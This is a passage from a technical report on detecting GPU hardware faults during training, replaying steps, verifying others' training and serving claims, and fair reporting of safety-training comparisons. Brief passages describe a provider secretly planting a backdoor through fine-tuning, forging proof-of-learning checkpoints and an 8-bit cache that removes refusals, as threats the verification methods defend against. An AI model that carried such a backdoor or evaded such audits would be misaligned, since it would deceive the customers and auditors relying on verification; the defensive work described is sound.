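AEGIS slowed Lei and colleagues' production training by 0.86%. It ran the algebraic checks on only a sample of operations to keep the slowdown this small. Without sampling, the average slowdown in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs was 1.6% with row checksums and 2.4% with both row and column checksums.

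Fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents in the deployment, and the algebraic checks and their warnings found six. But fingerprints covered more kinds of operation, and AEGIS used the algebraic checks less often, so these counts don't show that fingerprints are twice as sensitive.

AEGIS detected a fault on all eight faulty machines in the experiment, over ten training runs on each. No single check detected faults on all eight, which is a good reason to combine the checks. However, the comparison with the vendor's diagnostics is biased towards AEGIS, because AEGIS had originally detected at least one of these faults.

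The engineers also looked for errors that AEGIS had missed. They periodically repeated whole training tasks and investigated unexpected crashes. They found one more defective GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check.

Of the 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with faults that the engineers could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over one month, but offline diagnostics couldn't reproduce any fault on it. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. Lei and colleagues don't account for the last one.

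### What a small team can do

For a one-day fine-tune on eight GPUs, the chance of an incident is roughly 1 in 10,000, so a system like AEGIS would rarely be worth building. AEGIS's matrix checksums also require changes to the GPU kernels. A small team can get some of the same protection with much less work.

The most useful precaution is to run the 50-step determinism test described earlier on every machine of the same type, then compare the losses and the fingerprints of the final weights. The team should repeat the test many times, because one success proves little. A fault like the one that changed the loss in only one of 50 runs has about a 2% chance of appearing in each run, so 50 runs have a 64% chance of revealing it and about 150 runs have a 95% chance. The repeats can run overnight or between experiments.

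The team should record the loss and the gradient norm at every training step and stop the run if either becomes infinite or invalid. It should measure the norm before clipping, because clipping can hide an infinite gradient. The detector from Altenbernd and colleagues is a reasonable addition for a team that can accept the extra time per step, because their code is public and the detector doesn't need special kernels.

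If several GPUs hold full copies of the model, the team can compare fingerprints of the copies' weights and optimizer states after each update. Altenbernd and colleagues attribute this advice to Elsen and colleagues, but point out that the comparison misses wrong gradients. If a GPU calculates a wrong gradient, the error enters the average that every GPU receives, so all the copies change in the same wrong way and still match.

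Comparing repeated calculations can fill part of this gap. A team that already recomputes intermediate results to save memory can fingerprint the end of each repeated section and check that the fingerprints match. This was the most productive check in AEGIS. It works without changes to the matrix multiplication kernels, but it requires deterministic mode, and random features such as dropout must behave identically both times.

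When any check fails, the team should save the batch, the random state, and the weights and optimizer state from before the step. The fault may not appear again for days, and without this information nobody can repeat the calculation that exposed it.

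## Recomputing to confirm a fault or check a claim

An alarm during training shows only that a number looks wrong. To find out whether the hardware caused it, the team can rerun the step from the same state and data and compare the results bit by bit. Outsiders can use a similar method to check whether a model came from the training its developers describe.

### Replaying a suspicious step

Replay works only if the run used deterministic mode from the start, because otherwise healthy devices can disagree too.

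1. Save the batch, the state from before the step and a fingerprint of the suspicious result. Don't restart the machine yet, because a restart can hide a fault for weeks, as it did on one of the GPUs that Lei and colleagues studied.
2. Replay the step several times on the same device.
3. Replay it several times on another device of the same type, with the same software versions.
4. If the two devices disagree, use a third to see which one is wrong.
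5. If a device is faulty, take it out of use, go back to the last clean checkpoint and continue on healthy machines.

The pattern of agreement points to the likely cause:

| Suspect device | Second device | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replays differ from one another | Replays all agree | Intermittent fault in the suspect device |
| Replays differ from one another | Replays differ from one another | Software that isn't deterministic |
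| Replays agree with one another but not with the second device | Replays all agree | Fault that appears every time with these inputs, or different software on the two machines |
| Replays match the second device but not the original result | Replays all agree | Rare fault, or a saved state with something missing |
| Replays match the second device and the original result | Replays all agree | Bad data, a mistake in the code or an error in an earlier step |

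In the fourth case, the clean replays do not prove that the suspect device is healthy. A device that fails in 2% of replays will pass any single replay 98% of the time. Altenbernd and colleagues expect a replay to differ from a corrupted result because a GPU schedules its work differently each time. Because of that scheduling, a clean replay may mean only that the calculation ran on a healthy part of the chip.

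Removing the suspect device provides further evidence. In a job on about 10,000 GPUs, Lei and colleagues saw spikes in the loss and the gradient norm. After they removed one GPU and resumed from a checkpoint, the same steps ran without the spikes.

A fault may have already corrupted the latest checkpoint. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training, an alarm that monitored the loss detected only 16% of them, on average 127 steps late.

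Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and an alarm goes off at step 3,200. Healthy machines can replay every 500-step stretch in parallel, each from its stored checkpoint, and compare the final weights and optimizer state with the next checkpoint. If only the stretch from step 2,000 to 2,500 fails to match, the error occurred there, and the checkpoint from step 2,000 is the last clean one. The stretch from 2,500 to 3,000 matches even though it started from corrupted weights, so checking only the latest stretch would have missed the error.

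For a fine-tune that takes a day or less, it is usually simpler to train again from the beginning on another machine.

### How many replays are enough

If a faulty device gives a wrong result in a share p of replays, the chance that n independent replays all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Among the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, p ranged from 100% to 0.000001%, so the number of replays needed varies just as widely:

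| Replays with an error | Replays needed | Time at 2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 seconds |
| 2% | 149 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 17 hours |
| 0.000001% | About 300 million | 19 years |

The 2% rate matches a result from Lei and colleagues' tests, in which one of 50 small training runs diverged on a faulty GPU. However, one failure in 50 runs gives a poor estimate of the true rate. The 95% interval is about 0.05% to 10.6%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 27 to about 5,900.

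If all n replays are clean, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean replays, for example, the limit is about 1%. This limit applies only to the operations and inputs in the replay, so the same device could still fail often on other work.

Repeating a smaller part of the computation is much faster. Lei and colleagues could repeat their faulty matrix multiplication about 920,000 times, enough for a 95% chance of exposing a fault that appears once in 300,000 repeats. They estimate its error rate at two in a billion. This may be the rate per number in the output. It can't be the rate per multiplication, because 920,000 repeats would then almost never have shown an error.

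Isolating an operation can also make the fault disappear. When Lei and colleagues multiplied the inputs by various factors, the errors occurred only in certain ranges. Zheng and colleagues found that recording intermediate results in detail lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, probably because it changed the timing of the work. It is therefore safer to first replay the whole step with its original inputs, then remove one part at a time for as long as the fault still appears.

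### Finding one GPU among thousands

In a large job, the team may know that something is wrong without knowing which device to replay. Repeating the whole job until the fault shows up again can take more computing power than the training did. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a fault this way takes about 2.9 times the computing power of the full training run if the fault visibly changes the loss in 0.01% of steps, and about 2.9% of the run's computing power if it does so in 1% of steps.

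Lei and colleagues describe a method that Wan and colleagues used at ByteDance to find a faulty machine by dividing the machines into groups in two different ways. Suppose 16 machines form a four-by-four grid. The team replays the same deterministic work on each row and then on each column. If the second row and the third column give wrong results, the faulty machine is where they cross. The fault has to appear in both replays, so if it appears in 20% of replays, one pass over the rows and columns will locate it only 4% of the time.

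#### SDCHunter

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, a system that compares copies of the training job. Large jobs usually contain many groups of GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. Each group splits the model's layers into stages on different GPUs, and each stage passes its output to the next. The groups normally process different text, so their results can't be compared directly.

After an alarm, SDCHunter restores a recent checkpoint, divides the groups into two halves and gives both halves the text from the original steps. Each group has a counterpart that should produce the same bits, so SDCHunter compares fingerprints of the data that passes between stages. If two counterparts' fingerprints differ, a third copy on spare healthy machines shows which one is wrong. The engineers remove the faulty group, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint.

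Diagnosis of the removed group continues separately. SDCHunter replays the problem step on this group and a healthy one, then compares fingerprints of all the intermediate results layer by layer. The first mismatch identifies the operation and the GPU that ran it. The engineers then replay the same work many more times to confirm the fault.

SDCHunter works in two phases because detailed comparisons are slow. In the team's measurements, checking only the data that moves between GPUs added 4.3% to the running time, checking every layer added 36.6%, and checking every kernel added 683.9%. The complete system added 1.1% to 3.9% in tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, which the team summarizes as about 3%.

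SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance by the time the paper was submitted. Training now resumes within an hour of an alarm, and finding the defective GPU takes less than another hour instead of several days. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter detected every confirmed defective GPU in their records, while three offline tests detected between 20% and 37.5% of them. Those records wouldn't include a GPU whose fault had escaped every test, so SDCHunter's 91% detection rate on injected faults is probably a fairer measure.

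The first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest error rates in the paper. A fault that appeared in one replay out of 100 million would almost never show up in 100 steps. Measuring such a rate would also take hundreds of millions of replays, so these rates probably describe a short operation rather than a whole training step.

The comparison also fails if every copy produces the same error. In that case, the engineers rely instead on machines they already know to be good and on the vendor's diagnostics. Identical faults on separate GPUs are unlikely, but a software bug could easily affect all the copies in the same way.

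#### Google's replays

Zheng and colleagues report that Google also uses deterministic replay of training steps to isolate wrong computations when training its Gemini models, but that Google has not published details of the system. According to Lei and colleagues, the Gemini 2.5 team looked for unusual numbers and reran the suspicious computations.

Replaying only suspicious steps adds little to training time. If a lab replays one step in 1,000, training takes about 0.1% longer. However, this method misses errors too small to look suspicious. SDCHunter has the same weakness, since it starts only after an alarm.

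Comparing the weights on different copies of the model doesn't require an alarm to trigger it, but it misses wrong gradients. Running each step twice on different devices would catch most of these errors. It would also take about twice the compute, which makes sense for a short fine-tune but not for months of training on thousands of GPUs.

### Checking someone else's training run

A company that offers fine-tuning could stop training early to save money, or secretly add examples that plant a backdoor, and its customer sees only the finished model. If an auditor repeats the training on the same type of GPU with the same software and gets exactly the same bits, that confirms the company trained the model as it claimed. On a different type of GPU, the bits differ even if the company was honest, so the auditor needs another way to tell whether the hardware or a false claim caused the difference.

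#### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that developers save checkpoints during training as evidence of how they obtained the final weights. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the claim if the results are close enough to the saved ones. The method assumes that gradient descent is hard to run backwards, so someone who has stolen a finished model can't easily fake plausible checkpoints leading to it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) notes that the original aim was mainly to protect ownership of a trained model, not to show that a contractor had done its work.

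Accepting results that are "close enough" weakens the check, because the verifier has to allow any difference that hardware might cause in an honest run, and a forger can exploit that allowance. Several later papers showed how to forge such proofs, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024).

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifiers choose which stretches of training to repeat by looking for the largest changes in the weights, on the assumption that honest training usually moves them in small steps. A forger may also escape detection, then, by keeping every change small.

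Saving the weights at every training step also takes a lot of storage. For GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, Srivastava and colleagues calculate that it would take 2.78 gigabytes per step, or about 2.8 terabytes for 1,000 steps.

Cryptographic proofs don't require a tolerance, but they are far too slow for most models. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

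#### Recording rounding choices

Srivastava and colleagues make honest runs match exactly on different GPUs by having the trainer calculate each layer in 64-bit precision and then round the result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding removes them. Rounding fails when two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

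Suppose the GPUs calculate with five significant digits and round to three. The trainer's GPU gets 1.2349, which rounds to 1.23, while the auditor's gets 1.2351, which rounds to 1.24. To avoid this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor also rounds down and gets 1.23.

The auditor must not copy every rounding direction from the trainer. If the trainer gets 1.2301 and the auditor gets 1.2299, normal rounding takes both to 1.23, the first by rounding down and the second by rounding up. If the auditor copied "down", it would get 1.22 instead. The trainer therefore records a direction only for numbers far enough from their rounded values, and marks the rest for the auditor to round normally.

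The team tested this on three types of Nvidia GPU by training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning GPT-2. The trainer and auditor got identical weights with every pairing of GPUs. When the team used rounding alone, without recording the rounding choices, the weights diverged.

The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as before, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The record took up about 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. Almost all of it was unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per step. When the team rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits instead of 32, the GPUs' results matched without any corrections. Coarser rounding might make the record unnecessary for some models, but the team saw matching results in only two tasks.

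A dishonest trainer could try to steer the model by recording false rounding choices. If the auditor's result is close to a rounding boundary in n places, the trainer can choose among up to 2ⁿ sets of roundings. But each choice changes a number only in its last digit, and the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this leaves too little freedom to plant a particular backdoor. They found that changing the order of the training data altered the model much more than hardware differences did.

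#### Fixing the order of arithmetic

Arun and colleagues avoid the differences instead of correcting them. Their library, RepOps, makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so RepOps can calculate different entries in parallel while adding the terms within each entry one after another. Most of the team works at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in recomputation checks because it is building a network of computers owned by different people.

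This keeps part of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. Compared with ordinary PyTorch in the same 32-bit format, the extra time was:

| Model | Nvidia GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA) |

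RepOps supports only FP32, while most language models train in faster 16-bit formats, so a lab's real overhead would be higher than the table suggests. It also requires every chip to follow the same rules for rounding basic operations, and it works on only one GPU at a time. The tree-shaped sums in the later *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes*, described earlier, partly address the single-GPU limit, but they don't remove the differences between types of chip.

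Arun and colleagues prefer a fixed order because it needs no stored record and could work in lower precision. They also object that recording rounding choices depends on the assumption that hardware errors stay below a certain size. However, their method added 67% to training time in their best result, while recording rounding choices added 20% to 40% for the trainer. These figures come from different models and GPUs, so the comparison is rough. Neither method has yet been shown to work for fine-tuning in BF16 on several GPUs, which is how many teams do safety training.

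#### Settling a dispute

Once honest runs give identical bits, two parties can compare short fingerprints instead of whole models. If the final fingerprints differ, a referee can find out who is wrong without repeating the training.

In the protocol by Arun and colleagues, two trainers might run the same 8,000 steps and each save 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares the checkpoints' fingerprints and finds the first stretch in which they differ. Both trainers repeat only those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then repeat the 20 steps in which they first disagree, saving every step. This locates the disputed step after each trainer has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the training.

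The trainers then send fingerprints for every operation within that step. The referee looks at the first operation where they differ:

- If the trainers ran different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model.
- If they used different inputs, the referee traces the inputs back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation.
- If the inputs were the same but the outputs differ, the referee repeats that single operation.

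The last case requires about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The referee will always accept the correct result as long as one of the trainers is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their fingerprints match and nobody notices. The trainers should therefore be independent, and preferably not rent their machines from the same data centre.

### Checking answers without matching bits

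Exact agreement is often impossible when a company runs a model for its customers, because the company may use several types of GPU and its own kernels. For this case, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test of whether a provider's answers are close enough to those of a trusted copy of the model.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way many serving programs choose tokens at random. The program adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so they should nearly always pick the same token.

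Suppose the provider's answer begins with "I". In the verifier's calculation, "Sure" has a total of 5.31 and "I" has 5.30. Rounding could explain this gap of 0.01. If the verifier's total for "I" were 3.10, the gap would be 2.21, and the provider probably used a different model or different settings. When the provider and verifier pick the same token, the gap is zero. The verifier caps very large gaps and averages the gaps over many tokens.

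The verifier calculates each token from the text the provider produced, so one changed token doesn't make the two calculations diverge. This also lets the verifier process the whole answer at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. In training, by contrast, small errors carry over from one step to the next, so a fixed tolerance is much harder to set.

To decide how large a gap is acceptable, Karvonen and colleagues first ran three models, with 8 to 30 billion weights, on setups that they considered honest. These included two types of Nvidia GPU, used singly or in groups of four. They then introduced deliberate changes:

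- Compressing the weights to 4 bits was detectable almost perfectly from about 300 tokens.
- Compressing the key-value cache to 8 bits usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.
- Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was detectable in the two smaller models. In the largest model, the standard version of the test missed it when the verifier had to allow for different GPUs.

The second result matters for safety tests because Xu and colleagues found that an 8-bit cache can also remove refusals. A test with 440 prompts and 100 tokens per answer produces 44,000 tokens, which should be enough to reveal such a change. The provider has to share its seed unless the replicator tests at temperature 0, where no random numbers are involved.

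A simpler check measures how improbable the provider's tokens are under the trusted model. It needs no shared seed, and it detected the higher temperature in the largest model. But a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average improbability looks normal. Token-DiFR still detected the compression in that test.

The team's other method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations. It detected 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens, but the provider has to record and send the extra data. It also can't show that the model chose the tokens properly, because a provider could write any text, run the correct model on it and send valid activations.

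All these checks depend on which differences the verifier allows. For the largest model, one honest program differed from the others about as much as an 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison because allowing for its difference would have made real changes harder to detect. Someone testing refusals should be equally strict and allow only setups that give the same refusal rates.

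### What matching weights prove

If an auditor repeats a training run and gets the same weights, that is strong evidence that the stated code, data, settings and seed produced the published model. It doesn't show that the code was right, because the second run would repeat any mistake in the first. The evaluation needs a separate check.

Repeating a run exactly also doesn't show that one training method is better than another. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and scores from single runs of either method have a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer trains ten models with the new method and publishes only the safest. On average, that model will score about 3 points better than a typical baseline model. An auditor who repeats the published run will get the same model and the same misleading score.

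The auditor can prevent this by choosing the seeds after the developer has fixed the recipe. For a claim about the method, running new seeds is usually a better use of computing time than repeating the original run exactly.

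## What a report of a safety training comparison should contain

The advantage of a new safety training method is the gap between its score and the baseline's. A team can widen that gap by improving its own method or, often without noticing, by tuning or testing the baseline badly. A report therefore has to describe both methods in equal detail.

### How a weak baseline creates a false gain

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the share of harmful requests each fulfills varies across settings, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A team tries 20 settings for its own method and two for the baseline, then reports the lowest share for each. On average, the lowest of 20 is 3.7 points below the mean and the lowest of two is 1.1 points below, so the team's method looks 2.6 points safer. Retraining with the selected settings and new seeds would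 remove most of this gain if the scores differed mostly by luck. If the settings caused the differences, the gain would remain, but it would still come from the extra tuning.

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use their conventional settings. When Alderete and colleagues tried six learning rates for each method, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its conventional rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower.

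A second comparison in the same study had a similar problem. Training a LoRA classifier to write a reason after its verdict raised its accuracy by 4.0 points over a baseline that gave only the verdict. Halving the baseline's learning rate improved its accuracy by 1.7 points and reduced the gain to 2.3. The team didn't retune the new method, so the gain under equal tuning is unknown.

Tuning also needs data separate from the test set. Alderete and colleagues first compared LoRA's learning rates on the test set, where the better rates gained between 1.04 and 1.34 points. They calculated that picking the best of five rates could add 1.03 points by chance, so they moved the search to separate validation data.

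A wrong prompt format can harm results more than poor tuning. Berriche and colleagues traced a 48-point gap between one model and its peers to an incompatible template. In a safety comparison, a template mismatch could affect only the baseline if the team trained its own model, but not the baseline, with the test's template.

Copying the baseline's score from another paper is also risky, because the two tests may differ. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, retested four reasoning models from the company DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The models were the same, but the scores were higher than the official ones:

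| Model size | Official score | Score in the retest | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 33.8% | 40.3% | 6.5 points |
| 7 billion | 49.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 points |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 61.3% | 2.2 points |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 67.4% | 5.3 points |

One likely reason is that the retest always listed the correct answer first. When the team reordered the options or moved the correct answer, most scores changed by more than 5 points. Someone who tested a new model with this layout and compared its score with the official baseline could report a gain even if the training had no effect.

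Zhu and colleagues recommend rerunning the baseline under the same conditions as the new model. The rerun can go wrong too, so a report should give both the baseline's published score and its rerun score, and explain any large difference.

### Audits of published baselines

The best-known audits come from outside safety. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the model's score before training was far below its score in the developer's own release or in a standardized evaluation. In several, even the trained model scored below those results for the untrained model. The likely causes included the wrong answer format, faulty answer extraction, an unsuitable temperature and a short length limit.

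The paper *Spurious Rewards* reported that training a Qwen model with random rewards raised its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. The untrained model scored about 49% in that paper, but 64.3% in the evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Measured from 64.3%, the gains are about 6 points for random rewards and about 14 for correct rewards.

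This calculation may overcorrect, because it compares scores from two different evaluations. If the trained models would also have scored 15 points higher on the second evaluation, the original gains would stand. Checking this means scoring the models the same way before and after training, which requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask authors to release their weights and the model's answer to every question. They chose papers that had attracted attention online, so their audit doesn't show how common weak baselines are.

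Zhu and colleagues measured how much individual choices in a test can change a model's score. Each score was the average of 64 attempts at every question, and repeating an identical test changed it by at most 1.4 points. Using another version of the same mathematics dataset changed it by up to 3.9 points. Moving the instruction to the other side of the question, or splitting the model over two GPUs, changed it by less than 2 points.

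They argue that many gains claimed for open models come partly from favourable test settings. Their experiments show that test settings can produce gains of this size, but not how much of any particular published gain comes from those settings.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of baselines in safety training. Poor tuning and wrong templates can weaken a safety baseline in the same way, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

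### What existing standards require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires every paper to include a completed checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact, and rejects papers without one before review. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, so the conference is stricter about including the checklist than about following the practices in it.

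The checklist came from a reproducibility programme that NeurIPS began in 2019, which also included a policy encouraging authors to submit code and a public challenge to reproduce papers (Pineau et al., 2021). *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) focused on reporting how much tuning a result required.

| | NeurIPS checklist | Pineau and colleagues | Dodge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and runs | Error bars, and which variation they cover | Number of runs, with average and spread | Expected score for a given number of tuning trials |
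| Compute | Amount for each experiment, and whether the whole project used more | Average running time or energy cost | Average running time |
| Tuning | Settings, and how the authors chose them | Range tried and method of selection | Range tried, number of trials and method of selection |
| Software | Commands and environment needed to run the code | List of dependencies | Link to the code |
| Hardware | Type of processor and memory | Description of the computers | Description of the computers |

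None of the three has a specific question about deterministic settings or about hardware that computes wrong results.

The method from Dodge and colleagues makes unequal tuning visible. Suppose a team tries four settings, and the models fulfil 10, 12, 14 and 20% of harmful requests on the validation data. A single setting picked at random would give 14% on average. With two random picks, repeats allowed, the chance that the better one scores 10% is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The chances for 12, 14 and 20% are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the expected best score is

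(7 × 10 + 5 × 12 + 3 × 14 + 1 × 20) / 16 = 12

If the baseline's developers tried only two settings, the fair number to set against their result is 12%, not 10%.

Some evidence on compliance comes from the 2019 programme, under which the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half to about three quarters in a year. Alignment papers did less well in Navaie's small pilot, described earlier. Only one of the ten met the pilot's criterion for transparency and disclosure, and only one met its criterion for complete reporting.

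Newer standards cover evaluation more than training. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, introduced draft voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's AI 800-3 (2026) presents statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty of a benchmark score more precisely than current methods do.

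The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to score all models by the same criteria. But it allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one may work badly on another. Evaluators should record every change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

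This advice would help in a safety comparison, but the document excludes refusal tests and evaluations of how models tend to behave. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Companies sign that code voluntarily, and its requirement does not cover whether repeating the training would give the same result.

### Records that the software writes

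A run record is more reliable than a checklist because the training program writes it automatically, whereas a checklist depends on what authors remember and choose to disclose. The prompt-safety study by Alderete and colleagues has 437 run records, covering 108 training runs scored at four points each and five tests of untrained models.

Each record contains:

- the GPU model, its driver, and the framework and CUDA versions (CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs)
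- whether TF32 was on
- the commit, which identifies the exact version of the code
- a fingerprint of all installed software
- the layers to which the program attached LoRA weights, and the number of weights it trained
- the average length of the generated text and the datasets scored.

The program read the hardware and software details from the machine while running, instead of copying them from a configuration file. A second file holds the model's prediction for every test item. Separate scripts rebuild each results table from the records, and the team also recalculated every number from the predictions.

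Automatic records don't prevent mistakes. In one configuration, the program left most of a new output layer untrained. The records included the number of trained weights, but the team found the error only after the runs. They then corrected it and repeated that configuration. A program could catch such an error before training by comparing the number with an expected value. One seed also ran on a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory whose reported name matched the specified model, so records should include the memory size as well as the name.

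A bug kept one robustness test from varying the prompts as planned. The team hadn't kept the trained weights, so repeating the test would have required retraining, and the team dropped the result. At 4 bytes per weight, the final weights of all 108 runs would have taken up less than 100 gigabytes. The records are available to reviewers, but the team has not yet released them publicly.

### An example report

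In this invented example, a team compares a new method with ordinary refusal training on an open model with 8 billion weights. The team chose the six seeds before training.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new method lowers the share of harmful requests that this base model fulfils, compared with ordinary refusal training. No claim about other base models. |
| Result | 3.8 points lower on serving system A, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 5.6, and 3.7 points lower on system B. The interval covers variation between training runs, not the choice of requests. |
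| Reproduction of the baseline | Published score: 15.0%. Released checkpoint on system A: 15.2%. Average of six retrained models: 14.4%. |
| Tuning | Eight settings for each method, with two seeds per setting. Selection on 200 separate requests. New seeds for the final runs. |
| Compute | 16 GPU-hours per baseline run and 24 per run of the new method. Total for training: 888, including tuning and one failed run. |
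| Training hardware and software | Two servers, each with eight GPUs of the same type. Seeds 1 to 3 on the first server and 4 to 6 on the second, for both methods. Versions and commit in the run records. |
| Determinism | Deterministic mode on from the first step. Identical weights after a 50-step test on both servers. |
| Serving systems | A: vLLM on the training GPUs. B: SGLang on another type of GPU. Same template, length limit, 16-bit cache and judge. Temperature 0 and batch-invariant kernels on both. |
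| Checks on the score | Human reader agreed with the judge on 96 of 100 answers. No empty or cut-off answers. Refusals of harmless requests: 4% for the baseline, 5% for the new method. |
| Discarded or restarted runs | Baseline seed 4 stopped halfway because the disk was full. Restarted from the beginning with the same seed. No completed final runs left out. |
| Hardware faults | None found in 50 repeats of the 50-step test on each server before training. Alarms during training only for infinite or invalid losses. No search for smaller errors. |
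| Released material | Code, settings, run records, all tuning scores and a label for every answer. No harmful answers. |

The report also gives the percentage of 440 harmful requests that every final model fulfilled:

| Seed | Baseline, system A | Baseline, system B | New method, system A | New method, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
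| 3 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Average | 14.4 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

Readers can check the claim if they have the individual scores. On system A, the new method's worst model fulfils 13.0% of the requests and the baseline's best fulfils 12.5%, so a team with one run of each could have found the opposite ranking. Someone interested in security can use the worst scores instead of the averages.

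Readers can also see a weakness in the tuning. The team tried eight settings for each method, but runs of the new method took 1.5 times as long as baseline runs. With the same GPU-hours, the team could have tried 12 settings for the baseline. Whether equal trials or equal compute is fairer depends on the question, so the report gives enough information to judge the comparison either way.

The entry on hardware faults states what the team tested and what it didn't. A claim of "no hardware faults" would be too strong, because 50 clean repeats on a server could still miss a fault that appears in up to about 6% of repeats, and the alarms would miss most small errors.

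### Objections to fuller reporting

#### Cost

Extra seeds and tuning take computing time. Alderete and colleagues used 109 GPU-hours for their whole project, including pilots and follow-up experiments, and paid $88.60 for rented machines. Their models had only about 400 million weights, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost for a large model. In the invented example, tuning accounts for 32 of the 44 completed runs, and that much tuning might be unaffordable at a larger scale.

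Most entries in the report take almost no effort to provide, because a team already knows how many settings it tried, which runs it discarded and whether it checked for hardware faults. If it could run the baseline only once, it can say so and make a weaker claim.

#### Proprietary stacks

A company that is unwilling to publish its kernels or training framework can still disclose whether both methods used the same versions, and publish a fingerprint of the software. An auditor who later gets access can use the fingerprint to confirm that the software is the same, but not that it is correct.

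The company can also let outside researchers test the claim on its machines, with seeds and test requests that the researchers choose. A bug in the company's software would affect these runs too, so the researchers should run at least the evaluation on a different system, or rebuild the method on an open model.

#### Dangerous data and weights

Some safety datasets contain instructions for causing harm, and publishing the weights of a model trained on them could help an attacker. The team can still release results without the dangerous text. The archive from Alderete and colleagues identifies each prediction by its row number in the original dataset and omits the prompt, so anyone with access to that dataset can match predictions to prompts. If the dataset is secret, outsiders can recalculate the averages but can't tell whether the labels are right, so a few trusted researchers need access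 to the full answers.

Navaie proposes a formal version of this compromise in a code of research standards called ECAISA. The code has eight principles, including independent verification, and four levels of disclosure for research that involves dangerous information or trade secrets. A separate procedure settles disputes about what is too dangerous to publish. These rules would make it harder for a developer to use secrecy as a blanket excuse for withholding information, if the people who settle the disputes are independent of the developer.

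#### Checklists that change nothing

Authors can complete a checklist without changing how they work. They seem to meet the easy requirements and skip the demanding ones. In Navaie's pilot, nine of the ten papers had a substantial discussion of their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. When Navaie scored eight alignment papers against the full code, they got almost no credit for structured records of uncertainty or estimates of the remaining risk.

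Run records help because a program can check them. For example, a journal could automatically reject a submission if the number of runs in the records doesn't match the number in the paper. Such a check can't find deleted runs unless the researchers registered their planned seeds beforehand.

Reproduction by outside researchers is a stronger test, but they need a reason to do it. NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its 2026 conference, so that researchers can present reproduction studies alongside other research. The journal TMLR must accept a study first. The track gives researchers academic credit, but no access to private models or data.

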